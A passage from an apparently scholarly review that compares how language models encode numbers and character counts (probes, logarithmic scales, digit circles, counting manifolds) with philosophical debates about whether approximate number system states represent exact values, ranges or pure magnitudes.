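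However, the two coordinates would differ in precision. If noise has a standard deviation of 1 in both, a reading of n from the second coordinate has a spread of 100 for any n. A reading from the first has a spread of about 0.1 × n, which is 6 when n is 60. Reading the same activation would therefore give a constant error with the second coordinate and an error proportional to n, as in Weber's law, with the first.

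The range of numbers tested also matters, because a short stretch of a logarithmic curve is nearly straight. A linear rule for converting logarithms back into numbers gives 55.2 for 55 if it is exact at 50 and 60, but about 580 if it is exact at 1 and 1000. AlQuabeh and colleagues suggest that some earlier studies reported linear representations because they tested narrow ranges.

### Probe readings and spoken answers

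Zhu and colleagues' probe readings correlated strongly with the true numbers, but in every layer fewer than half of them were within 1% of the true value. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, trained similar probes on questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" For Mistral-7B, the probe explained over 99.8% of the variance in the numbers' logarithms, and its median error was about 2.3% of the true value.

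On numbers in scientific papers, the best probe explained only 51% of the variance, and its median error was 19%. With that error, half its estimates for 500 would fall outside the range from 420 to 595. The model itself may represent these numbers more precisely than the probe can read them. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that the model may encode numbers with different roles in a paper along different directions, which a single linear probe would miss. Their better result also depended on a narrow format. A probe trained on ordinary decimals explained 56% of the variance for numbers in scientific notation, and a probe trained on scientific notation explained 34% for decimals.

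Seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters got 50–70% right when asked, after a single example, which of two numbers in different notations was larger. A linear probe that used their activations got 93.5–98.9% right. Some of the models' wrong answers had nothing to do with magnitude. For instance, Llama-2-7B always picked whichever position had held the right answer in the example. GPT-4.1, whose activations are not public, got 94% right. It made errors at all ratios between the two numbers, but especially when they were close.

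When two numbers were within about 15% of each other, comparing the magnitude probe's separate readings of them was no better than guessing. The classifier, which used the activation after both numbers, did much better in four of the seven models. The coarse scale alone can't easily explain this, so those models may have compared the numbers in a more precise form than the magnitude probe could read.

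### Weber's law in the answers

Cacioli's comparison task avoided plain numerals to discourage exact comparison. The models chose between expressions such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Llama was correct 78.5% of the time overall. Its accuracy rose from 75.2% when the larger quantity was 1.05 times the smaller to 89.2% when it was three times the smaller. After correcting for Llama's preference for one answer position, Cacioli estimated a Weber fraction (defined as a discrimination threshold) of 0.20. This estimate is within the human range of 0.10 to 0.25 that Cacioli cites, but its confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 0.36.

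Llama's accuracy does not look much like human accuracy. With a Weber fraction of 0.20, the formulas in the previous section predict about 57% correct at a ratio of 1.05 and over 99.9% at a ratio of 3. Llama was far more accurate than predicted on the hard pairs and far less accurate on the easy ones. Noise in an internal scale should almost never make a model confuse 20 with 60, so Llama's errors on such pairs probably have another source, such as misreading an expression or a bias towards one option.

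Mistral's Weber fraction was 0.53, and the absolute difference between the quantities predicted its answers better than their ratio did. It scored only 50% when comparing ordinary numerals, because it kept choosing the option in the same position. Cacioli concludes that Mistral represents the magnitudes but lacks a working readout for comparing them. But both models got at least 97% right on the numeral comparisons in the causal test, so Mistral's failure may depend on the prompt. Qwen, which Cacioli added later, had a Weber fraction of 0.18, with an interval from 0.04 to 1.53.

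Llama and Mistral did no better than chance at comparing durations and distances, although the spacing of their activations was compressed for these quantities too. The questions mixed units, and "120 seconds" and "2 minutes" produced quite different activations, so the models may have failed to convert the units rather than to compare the magnitudes. Cacioli planned to use a single unit if this happened, but did not run that version.

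Cacioli preregistered seven hypotheses, and only the one about compressed distances succeeded. Five failed, including the prediction that both models' answers would follow Weber's law, and the chance-level results made the seventh impossible to test.

One of the failures concerned the "precision gradient". Cacioli defined local precision as 1 divided by the distance between neighbouring activations, and predicted that it would fall as magnitudes grew. It fell for numbers in Llama and for durations in both models, but not consistently for numbers in Mistral or for spatial distances in either model.

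This failure is weak evidence against a logarithmic scale, because the prediction seems to be backwards. On a logarithmic curve, consecutive whole numbers get closer together as they increase, so 1 divided by their distance should rise, while their discriminability should fall if the noise stays constant. The 26 test numbers were also unevenly spaced, with a logarithmic step of 0.11 from 9 to 10 and 0.41 from 10 to 15. When Cacioli divided out the step size, the measure was roughly flat, as expected on a logarithmic scale, but that analysis was not part of the registered test.

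### Do the models use the scale?

To find out whether the compressed scale affects answers, Cacioli trained a probe to predict the logarithm of the number, then pushed activations along the probe's direction while the model compared two quantities. In layer 5 of Llama, this changed the probability of an answer by 2.8 percentage points on average, about four times as much as pushing in random directions. In layer 23, where the distances fitted the logarithmic scale best, the effect was only about 1.2 times the random one. (The paper gives the size of the layer-23 effect as 0.001 in a table and 0.011 in the text. Only 0.011 fits the stated ratio, since random directions had an effect of 0.009.)

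Cacioli infers that early layers use magnitude for comparison and that later layers keep it for something else, such as predicting the next word. But the effects are small, and in Mistral the early and late ratios were closer, at 2.9 and 2.3. The probe also had 4096 weights to fit 26 numbers, so it fitted them perfectly in every layer, and many directions other than the one it found would have done so too. Cacioli did check that the main direction of variation in the activations tracked the logarithm, but a later layer could use a curved representation that shifting the activations in one straight direction would hardly affect.

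Zhu and colleagues had more success with a similar intervention on the results of additions. They pushed Mistral-7B's activations in the direction of larger numbers in layers 14 to 19 while it wrote its answer, and 73% of the answers became larger. In one example, the answer to 2936 + 3519 changed from 6455 to 12515. This is good evidence that the direction affects the size of the answer, but the test counted any increase as a success, so it doesn't show how precisely the model uses the direction.

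### Counting characters

The character count differs because the model has no numeral to use. Gurnee and colleagues inserted line breaks into prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted the breaks with high probability at every width they tested.

The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 traced a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of the variation between them. If the counts were arranged along a single line, either neighbouring counts would be very close together or the activations for high counts would be very large. The curve bends through several dimensions, which keeps neighbouring counts apart while the activations stay about the same size.

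An automated method for breaking activations into simpler parts, called features, found ten that track the character count. Each is active over one range of counts. For example, one is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. The ranges get wider at higher counts, much as number-sensitive neurons in animals are less selective for larger numbers. The probes that Gurnee and colleagues trained for individual counts also respond to wider ranges at higher counts.

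Wide features alone do not make the count imprecise. At 50 characters the two features in the example might be equally active, and at 52 the second might be slightly stronger. With little noise, their relative strength could then locate the count to within a character or two. Ten features were enough to closely reconstruct the averages for all 150 counts.

The classification probes provide more direct evidence of imprecision. After layer 1, the second layer in which the model builds the count (numbering starts at 0), their readings had a root-mean-square error of 5 characters. A reading of 57 for a line of 60, as in the running example, would be within the typical error. But the 5-character figure is calculated across all counts, so it doesn't show how fast the error grows with the count, and a different readout might be more accurate.

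Some of the error may come from how the model counts. In the first layer, several attention heads, which let the computation at one token draw on earlier tokens, together estimate how many tokens have passed since the last line break. They allow about four characters per token, then correct for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. If the corrections left an independent error of 1.3 characters per token, the total error after 15 tokens would be about 5 characters. Heads in the next layer refine the estimate, and the probes' responses narrow over the following layers.

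The model decides whether to break the line by comparing the count with the line width, which it stores on a second curve at the line-break tokens. An attention head gives each earlier token a score, the dot product of one vector computed from the current token and another computed from the earlier one. Some heads in effect rotate the count curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. Suppose a head lines up each count with the width six characters larger. At 60 characters, it gives its highest score to a line break that marks a width of 66. If the model's internal count is 57 when the true count is 60, the head responds most to a width of 63 instead, and the model overestimates how much of a 66-character line is left.

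The first such head that Gurnee and colleagues describe can't distinguish every count on its own, because its outputs are similar when 5 or 17 characters remain. The outputs of other heads, which have different offsets, vary most over other distances, and the sum of the heads' outputs separates all the values in the relevant range. Later layers represent the characters remaining and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't.

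Interventions confirmed that the model uses the curve. Removing the curve's main directions made predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. Gurnee and colleagues could also change whether the model broke the line by swapping in the averages for other counts in only the six dimensions of the curve.

A model can break most lines correctly even if the estimate in its early layers is off by 5 characters, because later layers refine the estimate and most decisions don't require an exact count. If 20 characters remain and the next word needs 6, an error of 5 doesn't change the decision.

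### The curve in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same curve in models with public weights. The team wrapped 1000 documents at 150 characters and checked whether each model predicted a line break where one belonged. GPT-2 models did so 12–20% of the time, compared with 64% for Pythia-410m and 78% for Gemma-2-9B. The largest GPT-2 model has more parameters than Pythia-410m, so size alone doesn't explain the differences. T-Tech suspects that the amount of wrapped text in the training data matters more.

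In the better models, the average activations formed smooth curves ordered by count, mostly within three dimensions. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, the curve made about one turn over the 150 characters. All the lines had the same maximum width, so the experiment can't show whether the length of a turn depends on that width.

Linear probes explained 87% of the variance in the count for Gemma-2-9B, 79% for Llama-3.1-8B and 36% for GPT-2. These figures look high for the first two, but they leave room for large errors. If counts are spread evenly from 0 to 149, explaining 87% of the variance leaves a typical error of about 16 characters. A count that was really so poor would rarely settle whether the next word fits, so the probe probably understates Gemma's precision. One reason may be that a linear probe reads a bent curve as though it were straight. (T-Tech's accuracy score also doesn't penalise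 breaks in the wrong place, which could make a model look better than it is.)

T-Tech did not intervene on the activations, so its results show that the curves exist in open models but not that the models use them. Its features peaked at positions all along the line, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but T-Tech did not report whether the peaks widen at higher counts.

### Exact digits alongside a coarse magnitude

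Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found that when Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. For a sum of 833, the model is more likely to give 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. If models represented numerals only on a coarse scale, their wrong answers should usually be close to the right one.

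The model also compared numbers that differ in only one digit. It got 94% right when the units digit differed, 97% when the tens digit differed and 92% when the hundreds digit differed. On a noisy magnitude scale, pairs that differ in the hundreds should be the easiest, because they are the farthest apart.

Levy and Geva then trained probes that look for each digit on a circle of its own. The probe for a digit t looks for the point

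(cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10)),

which puts neighbouring digits 36° apart. Noise that rotates the point by less than 18° leaves the nearest digit unchanged, so the readout can correct it completely. Levy and Geva make a similar point with the number 120. An error of 1% on a magnitude scale can turn it into 121, but an error of 1% in each digit changes nothing.

On numbers up to 2000 that were not in their training data, the probes got every digit right 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, averaged over layers. In Mistral's best layer they made no mistakes. A probe that looked for the whole number on a single circle was right less than 1% of the time. That doesn't rule out a magnitude scale, because 2000 numbers on one circle are only 0.18° apart, so a coarse scale would fail this test too.

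Levy and Geva tested whether the model uses the digit circles by moving one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which changes the digit by 5. For instance, moving the tens digit of 375 should give 325. The model produced exactly the intended number 10–15% of the time and came close about half the time, whereas a random number would be correct 0.1% of the time. The circles therefore affect the output, but the many failures mean the model may also use other representations, as Levy and Geva acknowledge.

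Other researchers describe the exact code as a set of waves with different periods. A wave that repeats every ten numbers can distinguish 57 from 58 but not from 67, while a wave with a longer period can separate 57 from 67. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that a probe based on this structure reads numbers almost perfectly from the initial vectors for number tokens in several models. One model, OLMo 2 32B, did not fit the pattern. In the others, vectors that deviated from the waves explained some arithmetic errors, and correcting those vectors improved accuracy. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) extended the test to numbers in ordinary sentences. Across six models, the wave-based probe did not do systematically worse than other probes.

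Cacioli's results are not evidence against such codes. Cacioli planned to look for waves only if the logarithmic and power-law scales fitted badly, which never happened. A scale that explains most of the variation in distances between numbers can still leave enough unexplained for an exact code.

Another experiment by Zhu and colleagues gives the most direct evidence that one model represents both a number's coarse magnitude and its digits. They asked Mistral-7B to add 5678 and 1234, and replaced its activation at the last digit of 5678 with the activation at the same place in 9999. A probe could read a value of about 9999 from the new activation. If the model had used that value, it would have answered 11233. Instead it answered 6913, the sum for 5679, so the replacement had changed only the last digit. The activation contained the coarse magnitude of the whole number, but the model used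 the digit for this part of the addition.

Evidence that one representation of a number is imprecise doesn't show that the model represents the number imprecisely overall. That claim also requires evidence that the model has no exact code for the number, or that the task being studied doesn't use that code. This is hard to show for numerals, because the model can usually copy the digits, and Yuchi and colleagues found that models compared numbers in the same notation without error.

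The claim that magnitudes are represented imprecisely is easier to defend for the character count. Moving the activation along the curve was enough to change where the model broke the line, although an exact code could still exist in the 5% of variation that the six main dimensions miss. The character count is therefore a better case than numerals for studying what a point on a magnitude curve represents.

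## Does a point represent one exact value?

Halberda argues that every state of the approximate number system (ANS) contains an exact estimate. He thinks what researchers call noise in the ANS signals how confident the animal should be in that estimate. If networks work the same way, a point on the character-count curve could represent exactly 57 characters, even if the count is unreliable.

### An exact estimate with a confidence signal

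Psychologists usually draw the approximate number system (ANS) as a row of bell-shaped curves along a number line, with wider curves for larger numbers. Many take the width of a curve to show how vaguely the ANS represents that number. Halberda thinks this confuses a limit on what an animal knows with a limit on what its states represent. On a foggy night, someone may know that they can't tell whether a dark shape in a field is a cow or a boulder, without concluding that it is something in between.

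Halberda's main argument is a thought experiment. Someone stands 9 to 15 feet from a wall, closes their eyes and walks slowly until they touch it. As they walk, they become less sure how far they have gone. Halberda predicts that the brain activity representing their position also spreads out, as it does in rats running in the dark, though he notes that nobody has done this exact experiment. Yet the walker still expects to hit the wall at one moment, without knowing when, rather than to sink into it gradually. Halberda concludes that magnitude representations come with a commitment to "one true value".

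In his view, the bell-shaped activity gives the mind both an estimate of the distance and, through the width of the bell, a signal of how much to trust that estimate. Fog can make someone less sure that a wall is 10 feet away without changing the estimate. Weber's law still links the two signals, since larger estimates come with wider bells. Gallistel (2021) takes a similar view in *The approximate number system represents magnitude and precision*.

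Halberda thinks the commitment to one true value would help children learn. If a child's ANS represented a group of dots as a blur of nineish and sixish, the child would have no right answer to look for. A child who assumes there is one right answer but is unsure of it has a reason to find a better method, such as counting. Halberda suspects the commitment is innate, but he also considers how children might learn it. For example, sight and touch can give the same estimate of a length with different degrees of confidence, which suggests that the length itself is stable.

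The thought experiment shows that the walker believes in one true position, but not that the walker's estimate of distance represents a single value. If a friend writes that she will arrive between three and four, her message represents a range, but we still expect her to arrive at one moment because we know independently of the message that people do. The walker may likewise know, independently of the estimate, that bodies have one position. The range and distribution readings can both accept that there is one true value. The example only counts against the odd view that the state represents the walker's position itself as spread out.

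Halberda's wording does not always suggest exact contents. He writes that the bell of activity "indicates your possible/likely positions", which sounds more like a range or a distribution. Clarke and Beck describe his view as precise numbers with a confidence estimate attached. But Clarke (2023), in *Compositionality and constituent structure in the analogue mind*, cites him for the view Clarke prefers, a numerical range with a probability distribution or confidence level attached. Clarke and Beck's reading fits better with Halberda's claim that the content is "exquisitely precise".

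A bell-shaped pattern of activity can be a single point on a manifold. If each of 100 neurons fires most for a different number, their firing rates at one moment are a list of 100 values, which is one point in a space of 100 dimensions. That point determines the width of the bell, because more neurons fire when the bell is wider. This width is different from the spread of estimates over many trials, which a single point doesn't have.

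Some researchers, such as Meck and Church, think each occasion produces one sharp value, and a bell curve appears only when researchers average over many occasions. Halberda says his argument applies equally well to their model. Their model does provide an exact estimate, but a single sharp value has no width to signal confidence, so some other feature of the state would have to provide that signal.

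### What smooth accuracy shows

Carey wrote that people don't experience the difference between eight and nine at all, because they can't discriminate them. Such claims assume what Clarke calls the cliff-edge model, in which accuracy at telling two numbers apart drops to chance once their ratio is close enough to one. If the model were right, the exact-value reading would be hard to defend, because no one's behavior would depend on whether a state represented eight or nine.

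Halberda presents two sets of results against the idea that accuracy suddenly drops to chance once two numbers are too close. In the first, more than 10,000 people aged 10 to 85 judged which of two briefly flashed groups of dots was larger. Their accuracy fell smoothly over four ratios, from 2:1 down to 8:7, and he reports that every individual's results were consistent with a smooth decline. In the second, a pigeon tested by Rilling and McDiarmid in the 1960s also got worse smoothly, and was still right about 70% of the time on 45 against 50. Halberda suspects that when accuracy drops to chance early, people have given up. In one of his own studies, so many trials were hard that many of the children became discouraged.

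The large sample doesn't rule out a cliff further along, since 8:7 is roughly where Carey places the limit for adults. Sanford and Halberda (2023), in *Successful discrimination of tiny numerical differences*, tested harder comparisons, and people were above chance on all of them, even 50 dots against 51. Clarke reports that they also compared a model without any cutoff with one in which people eventually start guessing. The model without a cutoff predicted the choices better for 398 of the 410 participants. (The intuition that there must be a cutoff is common all the same. Sanford and Halberda (2023), in *A Shared Intuitive (Mis)understanding of Psychophysical Law Leads Both Novices and Educated*, found it in people with and without relevant education.)

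These results undermine an argument Beck once made about the approximate number system (ANS). He held that an infant could represent 8 as fewer than 16, and 12 as fewer than 24, but not 12 as fewer than 16, because 12 and 16 are too close. ANS representations would then not combine freely the way the parts of a sentence do. If there is no sharp cutoff, the infant can make all three comparisons but gets the last one wrong more often. According to Clarke, Beck has since acknowledged the problem.

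However, accuracy above chance over many trials shows only that the states together carry information about order, not what any one of them represents. Suppose that, on the linear scale with a Weber fraction of 0.10, each state records only which range of ten the internal value falls in, such as 40 to 50 or 50 to 60. An observer who picks the higher range, and guesses if the ranges are the same, would be right 54.3% of the time on 50 against 51, compared with 55.6% for an observer who compared the exact internal values.

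Given several hundred trials, a system whose states represent nothing finer than a range of ten could tell 50 dots from 51, because noise often moves an internal value into a neighbouring range, and the larger number ends up in the higher range slightly more often. This doesn't depend on 50 lying at the edge of a range. For 55 against 56, the figures are 53.9% and 55.1%.

Other experiments that seem to count against exact values don't settle the question either. In *Sampling in Approximate Number Perception*, Sanford and Piantadosi found that the average of two estimates of the same stimulus tends to be more accurate than either estimate alone, and that people reported confidence ranges that followed Weber's law. They take this to suggest that people represent a distribution of possible answers. Averaging wouldn't help if someone stored one exact value and reported it twice, but it would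 help if they formed a new exact estimate each time, because the errors would be partly independent. Halberda's confidence signal could explain the reported ranges.

### The argument from imprecision

A more radical objection to the exact-value reading is that the ANS is too inexact to represent numbers at all. The reasoning is that numbers are exact, but 23 items don't reliably produce an ANS state for exactly 23. Clarke and Beck call this the argument from imprecision and find versions of it in Carey and Núñez.

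The conclusion doesn't follow without another premise. Clarke and Beck suggest that people who find the argument convincing are assuming a sensitivity principle, which comes in two strengths:

- **Strong:** if X has certain properties essentially, representing X requires sensitivity to all of them.
- **Weak:** if X has certain properties essentially, representing X requires sensitivity to some of them.

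The strong principle is false, though it would make the argument valid. Gold is essentially the element with atomic number 79, yet someone who can't tell gold from fool's gold can still want a gold watch. Similarly, the visual system represents distance even though it can't detect that there is always a third distance between any two. It can't distinguish continuous motion from a series of small jumps, which is why a string of Christmas lights seems to move when the bulbs come on in turn.

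The weak principle is more plausible, but it doesn't require exactness to be one of the properties. Clarke and Beck argue that the ANS is sensitive to a different property, which is that the number of things depends on what counts as one thing. The same pile can be ten shoes or five pairs, but its weight is the same either way. In the experiments they cite, thin lines joining dots into pairs made people see fewer dots, and small gaps in the lines greatly reduced the effect. The gaps hardly change the total area or brightness, but they change whether two joined dots look like one object.

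Clarke and Beck also consider a narrower principle, that representing a number requires sensitivity to whatever defines numbers, including their exactness. They reply that the principle relies on a controversial theory of definitions. It is also most plausible for concepts like those of someone who can count, which they don't claim the ANS has.

Carey and Núñez may not have meant that imprecision stops the ANS from representing numbers. Carey does argue that the ANS obscures the fact that each whole number is one more than the last, because it treats five and six as more alike than four and five. But Barth and Shusterman, in *Numerical cognition needs more and better distinctions, not fewer*, point out that she explicitly describes the ANS as representing number, and they read her as denying only that it could give anyone the concept of a natural number. Núñez and his coauthors have since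 said that their distinction between numerical and merely quantity-related abilities is about symbols, not precision. Clarke and Beck, in *Numbers, numerosities, and new directions*, reply that Núñez had earlier listed exactness among his minimal criteria for calling an ability numerical.

Clarke and Beck's case against the argument from imprecision seems convincing, but it doesn't show that the exact-value reading is true. They defend the claim that ANS states are about numbers, and a state can be about numbers without picking out one of them, which is why they can stay neutral on whether the contents are exact. In a comment on their article, Peacocke suggests that an ANS state has roughly the form "that many dots" but doesn't refer to one specific number. If he is right, the exact-value reading is false even though the argument from imprecision fails.

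### Whole numbers, fractions or real numbers

Anyone who thinks that a state represents an exact value also has to say which values it could represent. These might be only whole numbers, or they might include 57.3 and even √2. Clarke and Beck treat this question of grain as separate from whether contents are exact, since a range can be coarse, such as 5 to 9, or fine, such as 1.25 to 1.75.

Halberda likewise holds that the spread of the estimates doesn't determine the grain. *Endogenous precision of the number sense* somewhat supports this, arguing that the brain adjusts its precision to the task because greater precision takes more resources. The spread for 50 dots could then change between tasks while the set of available values stayed the same.

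The approximate number system (ANS) enumerates whole items, which is a good reason to think it represents whole numbers. Gallistel and Gelman argued that it represents real numbers. Duration is continuous, so they inferred that brains must represent it with a continuous magnitude. Rats seem to represent number with the same kind of magnitude, so Gallistel and Gelman concluded that the numbers represented must be continuous too.

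Laurence and Margolis object to the last step, because a continuous vehicle can have discrete contents. Clarke and Beck think the earlier steps are weak too. There is no evidence that any animal represents a duration of exactly √2 seconds. Weber's law also doesn't require a continuous magnitude. The number of neurons firing above some threshold is a whole number, and with the right kind of noise it would produce the law just as well.

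According to Clarke and Beck, Gallistel now holds the opposite view, that no physical system can represent an irrational number exactly. They think this claim is too strong, because anyone who writes "√2" has represented one exactly.

Clarke and Beck propose that the ANS represents whole numbers and some fractions. McCrink and Wynn showed six-month-olds displays with four blue pellets for every yellow shape, changing the totals but not the ratio. The infants later looked longer at displays with a 2:1 ratio. Denison and Xu had infants who preferred pink lollipops choose between two hidden ones, one from a jar of 16 pink and 4 black and the other from a jar of 24 pink and 96 black. The infants tended to choose the one from the first jar, although the second jar held more pink lollipops.

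Peacocke and Ball object that recognising a ratio is not the same as representing a fraction as a number. Ball suggests testing whether the ANS can add the quantities it gets from such displays. If it can, it represents fractions, because fractions can be added (½ + ¼ = ¾), whereas it makes no sense to add the ratios 1:2 and 1:4. Clarke and Beck welcome the test but don't know of any evidence that bears on it.

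The more precisely a point specifies a value, the less often that value will be right. If the readings for a line of 60 characters average 60 with a spread of 6, a reading rounded to the nearest whole number is right about 7% of the time, and one rounded to the nearest tenth is right about 0.7% of the time. If the readings can be any real number, the chance of an exact match is zero. The exact-value interpretation is therefore more plausible for character counts, which are whole numbers, than for durations and lengths, which are continuous.

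### One value for each point on a curve

The geometry of a feature manifold seems to favour exact values. If the character-count curve never crosses itself, no two counts share a point, so x(57) belongs to 57 alone. Most activations lie slightly off the curve, but the nearest-point readout gives each of them a count:

n̂(h) = the n for which |h − x(n)| is smallest.

If each activation is assigned the value of the nearest point on the curve, every activation has one value, except for the rare ones equally close to two parts of the curve. Nothing on the curve marks where a range around a value such as 57 would begin or end.

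But each point on the same curve can also be paired with a range. If x(57) is paired with 57, it can also be paired with "within 10% of 57", and x(58) with "within 10% of 58", so different points still have different contents. The curve supplies neither the width of the range nor the exact values. Researchers got the exact values by sorting lines of text by their exact count before averaging the activations. If they had sorted the lines into groups of ten, they would have found 15 averages along much the same curve, each paired with a range.

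Another objection to exact values is surplus precision, meaning that they make the content more specific than the facts about the network justify. One reason is that slightly different pairings of points with counts fit those facts equally well. For example, if an activation lies exactly at x(57) on the logarithmic curve with a Weber fraction of 0.10, and all counts are equally common, the nearest-point readout gives 57, which is also the most probable count. But among all the lines that would produce this activation, the median count is 58 and the average is 57.9.

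Each of these answers is best by some standard: 57 is exactly right most often, 58 has the smallest average error, and 57.9 has the smallest average squared error. More data wouldn't help to choose between them, because all three follow from the same probabilities. If the state represents one exact value, something besides these probabilities must determine which of the three it is.

A defender of exact values could appeal to simplicity. Clarke and Beck point out that because mental representation is always noisy, we can always invent a content that fits the data slightly better, but doing so overfits. They use this to defend the view that the contents are numbers rather than something more exotic. The same argument would also justify ignoring pairings of points with values that include arbitrary adjustments, such as adding 0.3 to every count above 50. It helps less in choosing between the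 most probable count, the median and the average, which are all simple. For that, we would need to know which errors in the count matter most for the network. Training doesn't directly settle this, because it penalises wrong predictions of the next token, not wrong counts.

The other reason for the objection is that later parts of the network may not use the extra precision. Lines and words contain whole numbers of characters, so treating 57.3 differently from 57 would not help the model. If the next word is short and the line has plenty of room, even the difference between 57 and 58 does not affect whether the word fits.

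The best reply is to drop the decimals and let every activation between 56.5 and 57.5 on the curve represent 57. The difference between 57 and 58 sometimes matters, because on a line of at most 66 characters, a word that needs nine characters fits after 57 but not after 58.

This reply works best if later layers round, as digital computers do with voltages. The attention heads that Gurnee and colleagues describe don't seem to round. They compare smooth curves, so their output should change gradually as the activation moves from 57 to 58. The model would then respond slightly differently to 57.3 than to 57. That alone doesn't show that it represents 57.3, since a small change to the activation in almost any direction changes the output a little.

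If it is unsettled whether a state represents exactly 57 or exactly 58, one can still say that it represents one exact count, but that reading becomes hard to tell apart from one on which the state represents a range with vague edges.

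## Does a point represent a range, and are its edges vague?

A state that represents only "about 57 characters" may be correct even when the line has 60. Philosophers have proposed that the approximate number system (ANS) represents something inexact, such as an interval, an approximate number or an amount in a loosely defined unit. Defenders of each proposal have to explain how far the true count can be from 57 before the state is wrong.

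### Intervals and approximate numbers

The simplest inexact content is an interval with exact limits, such as "at least 51 and at most 63 characters", which covers 13 counts. Clarke and Beck cite Ball for the interval view, but his example is less definite. In *On Representational Content and Format in Core Numerical Cognition*, Ball discusses quantifiers such as "at least two" and "exactly two", which concern how many things have some property. He adds "approximately sixteen", which he takes to be true of fifteen things and false of four. This leaves open whether "approximately sixteen" is true of twelve.

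Clarke and Beck suggest that the ANS differs from counting in how it represents numbers, not in what it represents. Ball, in *Sizes, Ratios, Approximations*, replies that this can't be the whole difference if the ANS attributes approximate numbers. If a collection has nine items, "eight" is incorrect but "roughly eight" is correct, so the two descriptions attribute different properties. This seems right, but it doesn't show whether the ANS attributes exact or approximate numbers.

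Lyons (2021), in *Contents of the approximate number system*, argues that ANS contents are "genuinely approximate". Clarke and Beck report his example of "13ish" and reply that an interval or a probability distribution would capture this content. They add that if Lyons means something else, they can't tell what it is. One possibility is that "13ish" is vague. There may be no fact about whether 16 is 13ish, whereas any interval either includes 16 or excludes it.

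Their other reply is harder to answer. If people who glimpse 10 dots always represented "8 to 12 dots", they should be able to report the middle of the range and answer 10 every time. They can't, so some of the imprecision must come from outside the content.

People's estimates become gradually less common further from the average. A defender of ranges could say that people pick a number from the range because they have no access to its middle. But if they picked at random from 8 to 12, they would answer 8 as often as 10 and would never answer 13.

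A better view is that the states are both noisy and inexact. In an earlier example, five lines of 60 characters gave readings of 57, 60, 62, 59 and 61. If each state represents a range of six characters either side of its reading, the ranges run from 51–63 for the lowest reading to 56–68 for the highest. All five ranges include 60, so all five states are correct even though noise makes them differ.

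### Pure magnitudes

Another proposal is that the ANS represents something more general than number. Clarke and Beck describe Tyler Burge's version, which draws on the ancient Greek mathematician Eudoxus and holds that the ANS represents pure magnitudes. This category includes numbers, which are discrete, as well as lengths, weights and durations, which are continuous. Pure magnitudes can stand in ratios without being amounts of anything in particular. Buijsman (2021), in *Second-order characteristics don't favor a number-representing ANS*, gives the example of the ratio 2 cm : 3 cm, which is also the ratio 2 kg : 3 kg.

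In *Representation of pure magnitudes in ANS*, Gross, Kowalsky and Burge (2021) defend this proposal as the more economical explanation. In Clarke and Beck's summary, Gross and colleagues point out that the ANS doesn't count, match items one to one or step from each number to the next, so whole numbers have more structure than it uses. Clarke and Beck reply that pure magnitudes have even more structure. The Greeks introduced them partly to handle ratios such as that of a square's diagonal to its side (√2), and there is no evidence that the ANS is sensitive to irrational numbers.

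Clarke and Beck also object that number depends on what counts as one item, since six shoes are three pairs, whereas pure magnitudes in general don't. Gross and colleagues could avoid this objection by choosing the kind of pure magnitude that measures how many members a collection has, but Clarke and Beck think that this kind simply is number. Ball agrees that the ANS doesn't represent a magnitude that is neither discrete nor continuous, because he thinks there are no such magnitudes. But he allows that it might represent the size of a collection without representing that sizes vary in whole steps.

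Even if Burge is right, it doesn't follow that ANS states represent ranges. A state can represent an exact amount without specifying the kind of quantity. For example, a language model's state might represent that exactly 57/66 of a line is full without distinguishing between characters, tokens and printed width.

### A loosely defined unit

Buijsman adds the missing imprecision by proposing that the ANS represents pure magnitudes using vehicles whose unit of measurement is imprecise. He develops the idea with a formal model from measurement theory, the mathematical study of how numbers can represent quantities.

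In measurement theory, a scale for length must respect order, so that a longer rod gets a larger number. It must also respect addition, so that two rods laid end to end get the sum of their numbers. Any two scales φ and φ′ that meet both conditions are related by

φ′ = kφ,

where k is a positive number. Changing k changes the unit, as when we switch from centimetres to inches, and nothing about the rods makes one unit the right one. Buijsman argues that this freedom fits the approximate character of the ANS.

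A loose unit could lead to Weber's law. Suppose a state represents 57 units, and the unit could be anything from 0.9 to 1.1 characters. The state then covers about 51 to 63 characters, while a state that represents 10 units covers only 9 to 11. The range widens in proportion to the quantity, as the spread does under scalar variability.

This explains errors in comparison only if the unit can differ between the two states. If they share a unit, 58 units is more than 57 however large the unit is, so a comparison would never go wrong. A shared loose unit could therefore explain why people are bad at estimating a number, but not why they also make mistakes when saying which of two numbers is larger.

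Buijsman doesn't apply the idea to whole numbers directly because he thinks their only possible unit is 1, so they can't be indeterminate. Lengths, by contrast, can be measured in centimetres, inches or metres. Clarke and Beck reply that people do use other units for whole numbers, as when they buy bagels by the dozen. They add that even if a single whole number can't be indeterminate, a range of whole numbers can be, so indeterminacy gives no reason to prefer pure magnitudes.

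Claude 3.5 Haiku first estimates the number of characters in a line by counting about four per token, which resembles measuring in an imprecise unit. If a token could be anything from 3.5 to 4.5 characters, a line of 15 tokens would have between 53 and 67 characters. But the model then adjusts for the lengths of the actual tokens. That adjustment would be unnecessary if the model represented only "15 tokens' worth of characters", so the later state probably represents something more specific.

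### Determinable properties in perception

Philosophers of perception have also applied the range reading to other properties. In *Perceiving Indeterminately*, Nanay describes someone looking at a scarlet dress as a dark room gets lighter. The dress looks reddish, then red, then bright red and finally scarlet. On Nanay's account, the visual state first attributes a determinable property, such as being reddish, and then increasingly determinate ones. Some other philosophers explain the change as growing confidence that the dress is scarlet.

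He extends this to magnitudes. In a colour space whose dimensions are hue, saturation and brightness, the region for red contains the smaller region for scarlet. He suggests that a range of magnitudes is likewise a determinable of any narrower range within it, so "45 to 69 characters" would be a determinable of "51 to 63 characters".

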